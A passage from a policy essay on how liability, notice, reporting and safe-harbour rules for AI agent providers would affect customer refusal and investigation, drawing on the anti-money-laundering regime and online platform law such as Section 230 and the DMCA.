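It is best for society if the provider investigates every account with a probability of harm between 0.3 and 92.5 per cent. (Grimmelmann and Zhang also count some benefit from harmful items, which would raise the lower limit very slightly.) The flagged accounts are in this range, with a 0.94 per cent probability of harm. The table compares the three ways of handling all 10,094 of them.

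| Response to the flagged accounts | Net value to society | Provider's profit with no liability | Provider's profit if it pays $50,000 per harmful account | Provider's profit if it pays $2,600 per harmful account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow them all | $15.2 million | $1.01 million | −$3.74 million | $0.76 million |
| Refuse them all | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Investigate them all | $18.5 million | −$0.51 million | −$0.51 million | −$0.51 million |

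Investigation is best for society, but the provider never chooses it. Under full strict liability, the provider refuses every account with a probability of harm above 0.2 per cent, because above that point expected damages exceed its $100 margin. It turns away 9,999 innocent customers along with 95 harmful ones, which prevents $4.75 million of harm but blocks about $20 million of lawful activity.

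Reducing the damages to $2,600 raises the provider's threshold for refusing to 3.85 per cent. If investigation were impossible, that would be the right threshold for society (4 per cent by Grimmelmann and Zhang's way of counting). The provider now keeps all the flagged accounts, both the innocent customers and the 95 wrongdoers. For this group, the result is the same as with no liability.

No other level of damages would persuade the provider to investigate, because it would have to spend $150 to keep an account that earns it $100. Damages affect only whether it prefers to allow a customer or refuse one.

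This causes de-risking, in which a firm refuses or drops whole classes of customers because examining them costs more than they bring in. Banks subject to anti-money-laundering rules are the best-known case. The customers who lose access may be no riskier than those who keep it. A provider would spend $150 to check a flagged account with a $5,000 margin, but a student or small charity with the same probability of harm would lose access. If every provider faces the same liability and uses a similar detector, a customer refused by one may have nowhere else to go.

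The balance also depends on how serious the harm is. Once a harmful account does more than about $210,000 of damage, refusing everyone the detector flags is better for society than allowing them all. A serious intrusion at a hospital could easily cost more than that, while most fake shops would probably cost less. In both cases, investigating flagged accounts is better than refusing or allowing them all, but the excessive blocking caused by strict liability is easier to accept when the harm is very large.

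### Why a duty of care fails too

A negligence rule looks like a natural compromise. The regulator could set the standard at 0.3 per cent, so that the provider pays for harm only if it allowed an account above that threshold without investigating. Grimmelmann and Zhang show that a well-chosen standard improves on strict liability at the lower end, because the platform stops spending money on investigations that aren't worthwhile.

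Above the line, however, the provider can comply either by investigating a customer for $150 or by refusing the customer and losing $100. It therefore refuses all 10,094, as it would under full strict liability. A duty that protects only potential victims gives the provider no reason to care about the customers it turns away. The standard is also hard to set, since the regulator needs to know the harm, the benefits, the cost of investigation and the accuracy of the detector. The rule becomes strict liability in practice if the line is much too low, and immunity if it is much too high.

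Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Liability Rules*, are more positive about both strict liability and negligence. In their model, each rule leads a platform to take efficient precautions, but the rules differ in how many customers take part. When the platform charges a price and the victims are bystanders, more customers take part under negligence. Paid access to an AI model fits this case when the victim is a bystander such as a hospital. But a rule that produces the right amount of precaution in general can still lead a provider to choose wrongly between refusing a particular customer and investigating them.

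One way to make the provider in the example investigate is for the government to pay it about $51 per investigation, slightly more than it would otherwise lose on each one. Covering all the flagged accounts would cost roughly $515,000. The government would have to fund this and would need a good estimate of the provider's margin, which the provider has a strong incentive to understate.

The law could instead make the provider compensate innocent customers it refuses. Hamdani mentions this possibility in a footnote, and observes that American law does the opposite by protecting intermediaries that remove lawful material. Compensation of $52 per customer would be enough here. If the provider had to pay the customer's full loss of $1,900, as well as full damages to victims, its decisions would almost exactly match those that are best for society. The weakness of this rule is that someone has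 to establish later that the customer was innocent, and wrongdoers will file claims too.

Another option is to require the provider to serve every lawful customer and let it refuse only those it has investigated and found harmful, a rule Grimmelmann and Zhang call "lawful must-carry". Under this rule and full liability, the provider investigates a flagged account, at an expected loss of $51, rather than allowing it, at an expected loss of $371. Its total loss of about $514,000 is roughly 0.5 per cent of what it earns on the accounts it didn't flag. A provider with thinner margins or a worse detector might not be able to afford this, and Grimmelmann and Zhang warn that a duty to serve can drive a platform out of business.

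### Notices, reports and safe harbours

Some rules make an intermediary's duty depend on what it knows. Under liability on notice, an intermediary becomes liable only after somebody tells it about a particular item or customer. One advantage is that the person complaining has often already done the investigating. For example, a copyright owner knows whether it licensed a song, and a defrauded shopper knows that nothing arrived.

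A liability rule based on notices can block too much because people can complain without checking. Grimmelmann and Zhang treat this as a signalling problem, in which a notice is useful only if people are more likely to send one about a harmful item than a harmless one. If complaining takes no effort and carries no penalty, victims may complain about everything that looks suspicious. The platform then learns nothing from the notices but is liable for every item they mention, as it would be under strict liability. Wrongful takedowns under copyright law are a familiar result. Lawmakers can make notices more reliable by penalising false ones or requiring specific evidence.

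A notice-based rule works much better for the fake shop than for the intrusion. Shoppers can identify the site and the firm that took their money, and a quick response still protects later shoppers. A hospital usually can't tell which company's model attacked it, and by the time it finds out, the data may be gone.

A rule that makes firms liable only for wrongdoing they know about can also encourage them not to look for it. Hamdani cites a 1999 news report that eBay avoided screening listings before they appeared, because knowing about an infringement could make it liable. Hamdani would therefore combine liability for known wrongdoing with a duty to monitor. Firms may also avoid monitoring voluntarily if doing so itself exposes them to liability. *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) describes research by Buiten and colleagues which found that the EU's e-Commerce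 Directive discouraged monitoring because it did not explicitly protect platforms that looked for illegal material in good faith. The EU's later Digital Services Act added that protection.

A reporting duty requires the provider to tell the authorities what it has found, but not to refuse anyone, so it causes less over-deterrence than liability for harm. It can be especially useful when the police hold information the provider lacks, such as a link between one account and several known frauds. But if the law punishes missed reports and not unnecessary ones, the provider in the example will report all 10,094 flagged accounts. The police will then have to look through about 106 reports to find each wrongdoer, so the duty will only have moved the cost of investigation to the state. Requiring the provider to do basic checks first, or to report only confirmed incidents, would reduce the burden.

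A safe harbour protects firms from liability if they take specified steps, such as closing the accounts of repeat offenders. It offers more certainty than a general duty of care if the conditions are clear, but a firm that falls short faces a sudden jump in liability. Under a duty of care, a negligent provider pays only for the accounts it should have caught, whereas a provider that loses its safe harbour may have to pay for every harmful account, which in the example means 100 accounts and $5 million. A provider that isn't sure whether it qualifies will therefore probably refuse more customers than the conditions require.

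A safe harbour with conditions that are too easy to meet can instead put honest firms at a disadvantage against competitors that profit from wrongdoing. *Safe Harbors and the Evolution of Online Platform Markets* (Beard, Ford and Stern, 2018) uses an economic model of online piracy to argue that minimal liability favours platforms that carry infringing material. Easy conditions can also repeat the flaw in the duty of care, because a provider will refuse a suspicious customer rather than investigate if refusal is enough to qualify.

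### Combining duties with strict liability

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) argues that the best regime usually combines strict liability with specific duties. The paper is about companies whose employees break the law, but a gatekeeper's relationship with its customers raises many of the same problems.

Strict liability is good at encouraging what Arlen and Kraakman call preventive measures, which make wrongdoing harder or less profitable without making anyone more likely to catch it. For example, a pharmaceutical company can improve the locks on its warehouse. The company knows its own business better than a court does, so it makes sense to charge it for the harm and let it choose the measures.

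Policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, deter wrongdoers by making them more likely to be caught, but they also produce evidence against the company. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI provider is strictly liable for $50,000 whenever a customer misuses its model, and that outsiders trace only one incident in ten back to it. Its expected liability for an incident is $5,000 if it stays silent and $50,000 if it reports. The provider is therefore better off not reporting, and may be even better off keeping no logs. Arlen and Kraakman call these "perverse effects", and they can lead a firm to avoid policing altogether.

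A duty to monitor and report avoids this problem because it penalizes the firm for failing to look rather than for what it finds. It also makes the firm's threat to investigate employees more credible. Without a legal penalty for not investigating, employees may doubt that the firm will follow through after the damage is done. But a duty covers only the precautions that a regulator or court thought to specify, and does little to encourage others.

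Arlen and Kraakman prefer a "composite" regime, in which penalties start high and fall substantially for firms that carry out their monitoring and reporting duties. A firm that fulfils all these duties still pays a residual penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. If outsiders or the firm itself bring half of all incidents to light, for example, the residual penalty for a $50,000 harm is $100,000, so the firm pays the full cost on average. The United States has used a regime of this general type since 1991, when its federal sentencing guidelines for companies began to reduce penalties for firms with compliance programmes. Arlen and Kraakman thought the guidelines didn't do enough to encourage monitoring and reporting.

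Their regime needs changes for gatekeepers. An employer collects much of the value of its employees' work, so it has good reason not to dismiss everyone who looks suspicious. The provider in the worked example collects only $100 of the $2,000 an innocent account is worth. If it still had to pay $50,000 for each harmful account after meeting all its other duties, it would go back to refusing everyone the detector flagged.

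Adding a duty to investigate flagged customers before refusing them largely solves the problem. The provider would then find the 95 flagged wrongdoers and pay only for the five its detector missed. That comes to $250,000, or about 25 cents for each account it didn't flag, which is too little to make it turn away ordinary customers. The provider would still save $50,000 for each additional wrongdoer its detector learned to catch, so the residual liability gives it a reason to improve in ways the regulator may not have thought of.

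This works less well if the provider makes mistakes in its investigations. Once it misses more than about a fifth of the flagged wrongdoers, expected damages on the customers it has cleared exceed its $100 margin, and it will want to refuse them too. A lower residual penalty for accounts that the provider investigated properly would help, and would follow Arlen and Kraakman's principle of penalizing firms less when they carry out their duties.

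### How far competition and better screening help

Defenders of strict liability can reply that the market will prevent much of this over-deterrence. An innocent customer in the worked example loses $1,900 when the provider closes the account, so they would pay the extra $51 that makes an investigation worthwhile for the provider. The provider could charge flagged customers an examination fee. If it did not, a competitor could win those customers by treating them better.

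Hamdani accepts that competition limits over-deterrence but argues that it won't eliminate the problem. Customers rarely know how strict a provider's screening is before they sign up, and most choose on price and quality. A provider that advertises light monitoring gives future plaintiffs evidence against it. It also attracts wrongdoers, which raises its liability costs and prices and eventually drives honest customers to stricter competitors. An examination fee avoids some of these problems, since few criminals would pay for a check they expected to fail. The fee is most realistic for businesses that depend on the service and can supply documents, whereas a student experimenting with an agent might give up.

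Competition can worsen the problem by reducing margins. If rivals force the provider's margin down from $100 to $20, a strictly liable provider will refuse any account with a probability of harm above 0.04 per cent, and it will have even less reason to spend $150 on an investigation.

Better automated screening is probably the stronger reply. If an AI system could examine an account as reliably as a person for $5, the provider would investigate flagged accounts even under full strict liability. In the example, it would do so at any cost below about $99 per investigation. A more accurate detector would also help. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent accounts instead of 1 per cent, the number of innocent customers at risk would fall from 9,999 to about 1,000. Refusing everyone it flagged would then be better for society than allowing them all, although about eleven innocent customers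 would still lose their accounts for every wrongdoer refused.

These improvements may be smaller in practice because the example assumes that an investigation always finds the truth. Legitimate security testing can look just like an attack, and to tell them apart, an automated system may have to obtain and verify a contract between the tester and the client. Criminals can also forge documents and adjust their behaviour until the detector stops flagging them.

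Large providers will benefit most from automation, because they can spread the cost of building a system over millions of accounts. Lefouili and Madio warn that applying the same liability rules to every platform could make the largest ones more dominant. Customers would then have fewer alternatives when a provider refused them by mistake.

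## What anti-money-laundering rules achieved and cost

Banks have had such duties for more than fifty years, so their record is the best available test of the theory. Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime so that they look lawful. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records and report large cash transactions. In 1989 the G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards for other countries. *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (Ferwerda, 2018) reports that nearly every country now has a framework based on the task force's 40 recommendations.

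### What a bank must do

When someone opens an account, an American bank must collect a name, address, date of birth and identification number, and verify enough of them to be reasonably sure who the customer is. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Otherwise a launderer could hide behind a shell company, which does no real business.

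The bank then rates the customer's risk from facts such as line of business and the countries involved, and watches high-risk customers more closely. In *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (2022), dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues explain that the United States and Europe adopted this risk-based approach because fixed rules had led to excessive and useless reporting.

Banks keep monitoring an account for as long as it is open. Software flags payments that don't fit what the bank knows about the customer, such as large foreign transfers to a small café, and staff review the alerts. If a transaction of $5,000 or more still looks suspicious, the bank generally has to send the government a suspicious activity report (SAR). It has 30 days from detecting the facts that prompted the report, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect, according to Mondaq. The bank must also file a currency transaction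 report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not anything looks wrong.

Filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) doesn't oblige a bank to stop the payment or close the account. In Kraakman's terms, a bank that files a report and keeps serving the customer is a whistleblower, and it acts as a gatekeeper only when it turns the customer away.

A bank that files a suspicious activity report on a customer may not tell the customer about it. The *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and the banking regulators, says that disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file the reports. The ban covers only the report and anything that would reveal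 it. A bank may still discuss the underlying transactions, or tell a customer that it is closing the account over suspected fraud. Banks had asked for this clarification because many weren't sure how much they could say.

Finally, examiners check each bank's compliance programme, which must include internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training and independent testing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) that regulators cited about 23 per cent of the banks they supervised for violations each year from 2015 to 2018. Few of the violations concerned weaknesses in the programme itself. Large fines are rare. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in three cases, nearly all of it on TD Bank.

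The fines punish a bank for a poor compliance programme, not for the harm its customers did. The regime is therefore much closer to a duty of care than to strict liability, although a bank can't be sure how an examiner will judge its decisions.

### An archive more than an alarm

American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) and 21.5 million currency transaction reports in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The reports go into a database that 464 law enforcement, regulatory and security agencies can search directly. Some federal agencies also search the data from their own systems. Together, agencies ran about 64 million searches that year, but this is weak evidence that the reports are useful, since a search may turn up nothing.

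Estimates of the share of reports that investigators use are low, but they measure different things. According to TaxLive's summary, *From Suspicion to Action*, a study by the EU's police agency, Europol, found that EU authorities received almost a million suspicious transaction reports in 2014 and investigated about 10 per cent of them further. That share had barely changed since 2006. More than 65 per cent of the reports came from Britain and the Netherlands. Dutch firms report "unusual" transactions, a wider category than suspicious ones, so comparing national totals is misleading. The Dutch count rose from 2.3 million in 2023 to almost 3.5 million in 2024 (AML Intelligence, 2025).

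In the United States, the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, studied more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs) that banks filed in 2017 and found that about 4 per cent led to any follow-up from law enforcement. Banks may not hear about every use of a report, so the true figure could be higher. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) relied on access records instead and found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4 per cent of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The $10,000 threshold for filing a cash report dates from 1972. Raising it to about $72,880 to match inflation would have removed at least 90 per cent of cash reports in every year since 2014.

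Starting from the investigations gives a much better picture. IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) covers the criminal investigators of the US tax authority. They searched the data in 94 per cent of their cases, and 88.6 per cent of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one filing on the main subject. But only 11.7 per cent of investigations began with a filing, and SARs accounted for 89.3 per cent of those, so roughly one investigation in ten started with a SAR. (A Cato Institute (2026) critique takes the 11.7 per cent to mean SARs alone.)

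These figures are compatible because a database can hold millions of reports that nobody opens and still have something useful about most suspects. Investigators seldom discover crimes through the reports, but once they have a suspect's name, they can often use the reports to find that person's other accounts and associates. In GAO's 2020 survey of six federal agencies, more than 72 per cent of staff had used the reports in investigations, most often finding them useful for identifying new subjects or expanding existing cases.

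Even this evidence has limits. People who handle a lot of cash often have filings on them, so a filing on a suspect may have contributed nothing to the conviction. In FinCEN's latest user survey, 91 per cent of respondents considered the data valuable, but FinCEN cautions that low response rates may make the results less useful. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) reports response rates of between 2 and 10 per cent in the 2018 to 2022 surveys. It also found no comprehensive government-wide data on what financial crime investigations achieve, so the government can't say how many crimes its largest gatekeeping regime has helped to solve in half a century. The Justice Department gave a drug enforcement task force organisation the job of improving those data, then closed the organisation in 2025.

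### Criminal money seized, and Pol's critique

In the best-known case against the regime, *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Ronald Pol asks whether it is "the world's least effective policy experiment". He estimates that the rules affect less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances and cost more than a hundred times what authorities recover. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying sums. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

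All three numbers are rough, and Pol concedes in the abstract that the data are "poorly validated". The $3 trillion is necessarily a guess, because criminals don't report their income. Other estimates of the share seized are higher, at 0.2 per cent in a 2011 United Nations estimate cited by interest.co.nz and barely 1 per cent in a Europol figure for the EU cited by Professional Security. The estimates differ by a factor of ten, but even the highest implies that criminals keep about 99 per cent of their money.

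The compliance figure is also hard to check. GAO examined 11 American banks and found direct costs in 2018 of between $14,000 and $21 million each. These costs were about 2 per cent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 per cent at each of the three largest. Eleven banks can't represent a whole industry, and direct costs exclude customers' lost time. Still, the pattern supports the worry that gatekeeping duties favour large firms. Estimates of the time needed to file a single suspicious activity report (SAR) also vary widely. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* compares FinCEN's figure of 1.98 hours with 21.41 hours in a Bank Policy Institute survey. Filing 4.8 million SARs would take about 5,000 full-time employees at FinCEN's rate and about 50,000 at the survey's.

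A more basic objection is that the main purpose is to reduce crime, not to seize money. In an earlier paper, *Uncomfortable truths?*, Pol himself calls the share of funds seized an "interim proxy" for effectiveness. If laundering is slow, risky and expensive, drug dealing and fraud pay less, and some people won't take them up. That benefit would never appear in seizure statistics. Convictions count too. In fiscal 2023 to 2025, the tax investigators' cases with filings on the main subject had a 98 per cent conviction rate and an average sentence of 42 months.

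But nobody has measured the deterrence, so defenders can't assume it is large. The seizure figure may also overstate what the rules achieved, because police would have found some of the $3 billion without help from banks. Pol's ratio is too crude to prove that the regime fails, but it does show that recovered money can't justify the cost. The case for the regime therefore has to rest on deterrence and investigations.

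FinCEN gets better recovery rates when it acts on a particular theft. Its Rapid Response Program passes reports of cyber-enabled theft to counterpart agencies abroad, which try to freeze the money before it moves on. In fiscal 2025 victims reported $362.6 million through the programme. Partners froze about half of that, $182.2 million, and $95.5 million of the frozen money went back to victims. The programme had only 392 referrals that year and probably handles the more promising cases. But it starts with a victim who knows a crime has happened, and it is built to move fast.

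### When every report is a false alarm

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) shows why fining banks for missing launderers can lead the police to catch fewer of them, even though banks file more reports. In the model, a bank monitors transactions and reports suspicious ones to the government, which uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. The bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering. As the fine rises, the bank starts reporting transactions that are less suspicious, so its reports become less informative.

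The argument assumes that investigators can follow up only some reports, and that they can't tell how suspicious the bank was because a worried bank and a merely cautious one submit much the same form.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank has 100 transactions with a 50 per cent chance of being laundering, 1,000 with a 5 per cent chance and 10,000 with a 0.2 per cent chance. A report costs the bank $200, so it reports a transaction whenever the expected fine for not reporting it is higher than that. The police can investigate 100 reports and have to pick them at random.

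| Fine per missed case | Reports filed | Laundering cases among them | Cases the police find |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $10,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9 |
| $200,000 | 11,100 | 120 | 1 |

When the fine for failing to report laundering is at its highest, the bank reports every case, but it also reports so many innocent transactions that the police find almost none of the laundering. The bank is following the rules, and reporting less would risk the fine.

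Takáts suggests lowering the fine or charging a fee for each report. The fine must stay above zero, or the bank would have no reason to monitor. In the example, a fee of $1,800 per report combined with a $10,000 fine would bring the bank back to reporting only the 100 most suspicious transactions. Governments would probably find it hard to justify charging banks for reporting crime, but any other burden on filing, such as a duty to investigate first, would have a similar effect.

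The model fits some of what has happened. Cannabis is legal in many American states but not under federal law, so banks must file reports on cannabis businesses even when they find nothing else wrong. About 80 per cent of these filings report nothing suspicious, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025). The Egmont Group (2026), the international network of agencies that receive such reports, lists defensive or poor-quality reporting among the recurring weaknesses of less effective countries, particularly in sectors outside finance. Technology firms given the same duty might also report in this way.

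The best evidence on the other side comes from Italy. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after on-site inspections with banks that inspectors hadn't visited. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. This doesn't refute Takáts, because a bank that reports too little can improve under pressure, much as the number of real cases reported doubles between the first two rows of the table, and the damage comes later, when fines are high and there are few investigators.

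Search technology also weakens the model's assumption that investigators pick reports at random. An investigator who already has a suspect's name can find the one relevant report among millions. Extra reports therefore do little harm if the reports are kept for later searches, but a lot of harm if they are meant to alert investigators to crimes they don't yet know about. Regulators should decide how hard to punish missed reports based on which of these uses they want.

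AI may soon make banks' over-reporting worse. Jim Richards, a former bank compliance chief interviewed by Thomson Reuters, expects AI agents to guarantee more SARs, "not necessarily better and fewer". An agent that drafts a report in seconds removes most of the $200 cost that kept the bank in the example from reporting everything.

### Customers who lost their banks

Banks can also avoid compliance problems by serving fewer risky customers. GAO found that the banks in its 2020 sample limited higher-risk activities to manage their compliance costs. The customers affected by this de-risking often have few alternatives.

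The effect is clearest in correspondent banking, where a bank makes payments on behalf of a foreign one. Rice, von Peter and Boar found in a 2020 paper for the Bank for International Settlements that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even as the value of payments grew. Anti-money-laundering rules were one cause, along with low profits and bank mergers. A small island state may depend on two or three correspondent banks to pay for its imports.

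Charities and money transfer firms have had similar problems. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American advocacy group, about two-thirds of US nonprofits working abroad reported trouble with banking. Delayed transfers were much more common than closed accounts. In 2015, after criticism from its regulator, Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of firms that sent money from Somali Americans to relatives in Somalia, a country with hardly any working banks. The likely alternatives were informal dealers or cash carried by hand, which are harder for the police to trace.

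FinCEN (2026) makes the same point in a proposal to reform banks' compliance programmes, warning that broad de-risking may push people towards services outside the regulated system and make illicit finance harder to detect. Tighter rules can also displace criminals. Research described by the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) finds that international rules against money laundering in one part of the world can cause it to take hold elsewhere in different forms.

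A bank can also drop customers because officials pressure it. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment processors that gave fraudulent merchants access to consumers' accounts. It relied on Kraakman's reasoning that a dishonest merchant can change its name overnight but can't take payments without a bank. In one case Four Oaks Bank, a small lender in North Carolina, agreed to pay $1.2 million over its dealings with a processor that served online payday lenders.

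Critics in Congress accused the government of using Operation Choke Point to cut off lawful businesses that it disliked. They pointed out that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had listed payday lenders and ammunition sellers alongside Ponzi schemes as "high-risk" merchant categories. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014. In 2015, the Justice Department's ethics office found that the department's lawyers had not improperly targeted lawful lenders. The FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had played a minor role in the operation, but accepted that the list had created a perception that the FDIC discouraged banks from serving such merchants. The Justice Department ended the operation in 2017.

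Whichever account is right, the dispute exposed a weakness of informal supervisory pressure that formal liability rules don't have. A bank has strong reason to follow a hint from its supervisor and little reason to fight for a customer worth a few hundred dollars a year. The customer can't appeal against a hint, and a court may never see it. In 2026 American regulators adopted final rules barring themselves from encouraging banks to drop customers because of their political or religious views, or solely because of their involvement in lawful but politically disfavoured business that might hurt the bank's reputation.

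### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 concede

FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would change how regulators judge banks. It quotes the Treasury secretary's complaint that supervision has too often had a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". Banks would put more effort into high-risk customers and less into low-risk ones. Once a bank had set up a proper programme, only "significant or systemic" failures to carry it out would justify a serious penalty. FinCEN also states that no institution can detect and report every illicit transaction, and that a programme can be effective without doing so.

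This amounts to admitting that penalties for small mistakes had encouraged paperwork. It is close to what Takáts would recommend, since a bank that no longer fears punishment for one missed report has less reason to file pointless ones. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Guidance from October 2025 had already told banks that they needn't document each decision not to report. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to stop making firms verify a business customer's owners again for every new account. Gayed (2026), in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times a Year*, says this requirement applies to about 5.46 million account openings a year.

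*Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reports a debate over whether the reform will make supervision smarter or weaker. The sharpest dispute is over shell companies. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government. GAO found that an interim version of the exemption had already removed about 99 per cent of the entities previously covered. It recommended that the Treasury look for ways to fill the gap, but the Treasury disagreed (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Banks still have to ask companies who owns them, but the government has given up most of the register it could have used to check the answers.

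Europe is moving towards more central control. A new EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt began work in 2025 and is due to start supervising about 40 of the riskiest financial groups directly in 2028. A single set of rules will apply across the EU from July 2027, replacing much of today's national law. These changes respond to the risk that launderers will choose the country with the weakest supervisor. Europe had also been producing reports of suspicious activity faster than it could hire people to read them. The European Commission accepts that countries don't make full use of financial investigations, partly because police lack the capacity for such complex work. A directive adopted in 2024 obliges member states to conduct these investigations systematically in organised crime cases.

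### What would carry over to AI agents

Lawmakers could copy the record-keeping fairly easily. Verified identities and searchable logs would help the police after an attack, even if the provider had noticed nothing. Judging by the tax investigators' figures, record-keeping may be the most valuable part of the banking regime. It also raises the greatest privacy concerns, because a record of someone's work with an AI agent can reveal far more than a list of payments. Access to these records would need tighter limits than those on a database open to 464 agencies.

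Two lesser-known parts of the American system are worth copying. In the first, law enforcement agencies send banks the names of suspects through FinCEN, and the banks search their accounts. In fiscal 2025, 1,065 such requests covering 6,883 subjects produced 64,259 positive responses. In the second, more than 7,200 registered institutions may share information with one another about suspected laundering. Both help gatekeepers that would otherwise see only their own customers. An AI provider that knew which accounts were involved in an attack on a hospital could look for the same operator among its own users, and would be much more likely to be right than if it relied on a detector alone.

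The penalty structure would also carry over, provided that lawmakers apply the lesson of the reforms from the start. Firms should be fined for failing to run a serious programme, not for each wrongdoer they miss, and they should have to investigate before they report. Regulators would also have to tell firms which reports were useful. American banks have rarely had that feedback, because agencies usually don't track whether reports were useful, as GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found.

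Other features depend on banking itself. Supervisors have power over even reluctant banks because they can threaten to revoke their licences, but nobody needs a licence to run an open-weight model. Bank transactions are also recorded as standard facts, such as an amount, a date, a sender and a recipient. This lets a rule set a threshold that software can apply, such as $10,000 in cash, whereas no comparable threshold separates a security test from an intrusion.

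American banks send their reports to one authority, and similar agencies in 182 jurisdictions belong to the Egmont Group. Reports about AI agents have no obvious recipient. A cyber agency would want to know about intrusions and the police about fraud, while an attack that crossed borders might concern several governments. Without a single recipient, firms could end up reporting the same incident in different formats to agencies that don't share their files.

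Of these rules, the ban on telling the customer about a report would suit AI agents worst. Laundering usually follows the crime that produced the money, so a bank can process a suspicious payment, report it within 30 days and leave the police to watch the account. With an AI agent, the activity the provider sees may be the crime itself. A provider that stayed silent and kept serving the attacker in the ninety-minute Argentine break-in would have helped to complete it. To stop such a crime, the provider has to cut the agent off, which will alert the attacker.

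## What online platform rules achieved and cost

Lawmakers have regulated online platforms, which carry what other people post, sell or send, less consistently than they have regulated banks. This variation allows a comparison of legal designs, but only a rough one, because each law deals with a different harm and a different group of companies.

| Law | When a platform is liable | What it must do |
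|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (US, 1996) | Almost never for what users post, outside federal crime and intellectual property | Nothing |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (US, 1998) | When copyright law makes it liable and it has not met the safe-harbour conditions | Remove material on notice and drop repeat infringers |
| FOSTA (US, 2018) | When it promotes prostitution or contributes to sex trafficking | Nothing specific |
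| NetzDG (Germany, 2017) and Digital Services Act (EU, 2022) | When it fails to follow the required procedures | Handle complaints; under the EU law, also give reasons and hear appeals |

### What platforms police when they don't have to

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, American courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The section also protects services that remove material in good faith. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of a user's defamatory posts, partly because Prodigy moderated its bulletin boards. A competitor that moderated nothing had escaped liability four years earlier. Congress wanted the law to stop penalising services for moderating. Spier and Van Loo describe the passage of Section 230 as "legislating in the dark", because economists had barely begun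 to study platforms.

A federal appeals court soon extended the immunity to services that know about a harmful post. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man had complained repeatedly about hoax advertisements that gave his phone number. The judges reasoned that if complaints created liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about.

Platforms still police a great deal voluntarily. For example, American law requires firms to report child sexual abuse images they find, but not to search for them. In 2023 Meta's services sent about 30 million reports to the national clearing house, while Apple sent 267. A social network comes across more of this material than a phone maker does, but that alone can't explain such a large gap.

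Other services did very little. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), Herrick's former partner used fake profiles on Grindr, a dating app, to send strangers to Herrick's home and workplace. By Herrick's account, about 1,100 men responded, and Grindr failed to act on roughly a hundred complaints. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of his lawsuit, mainly because of Section 230. Backpage, a site that carried advertisements for commercial sex, was worse. A Senate investigation found that it removed words from advertisements that suggested a person was a child, such as "teenage", and then published them.

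Immunity therefore led platforms to do plenty of policing where users and advertisers wanted it, but little where harmful customers were profitable or the victims were outsiders. Misuse of AI agents often falls into the second group, as in the intrusion case.

Section 230 may give an agent's suppliers only limited protection. A cloud host that stores a fake shop's pages has a good claim to immunity because the operator supplied the pages. A model API provider has a weaker claim if its own model wrote them. The immunity would be of little use to either company in an intrusion, where the harm comes from breaking into a computer rather than from publishing.

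### Notice and takedown

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) gives online services a safe harbour from liability for their users' copyright infringement. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) lists two main conditions. Services must have a policy of terminating repeat infringers and reasonably carry it out, and hosts must also run a notice-and-takedown system. For a video host, it works like this:

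1. The copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the infringing copy.
2. The host promptly removes the copy and tells the user who posted it.
3. The user can send a counter-notice, declaring under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake.
4. The host restores the copy after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner has gone to court.

A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, so a host has good reason to remove material before checking whether it infringes.

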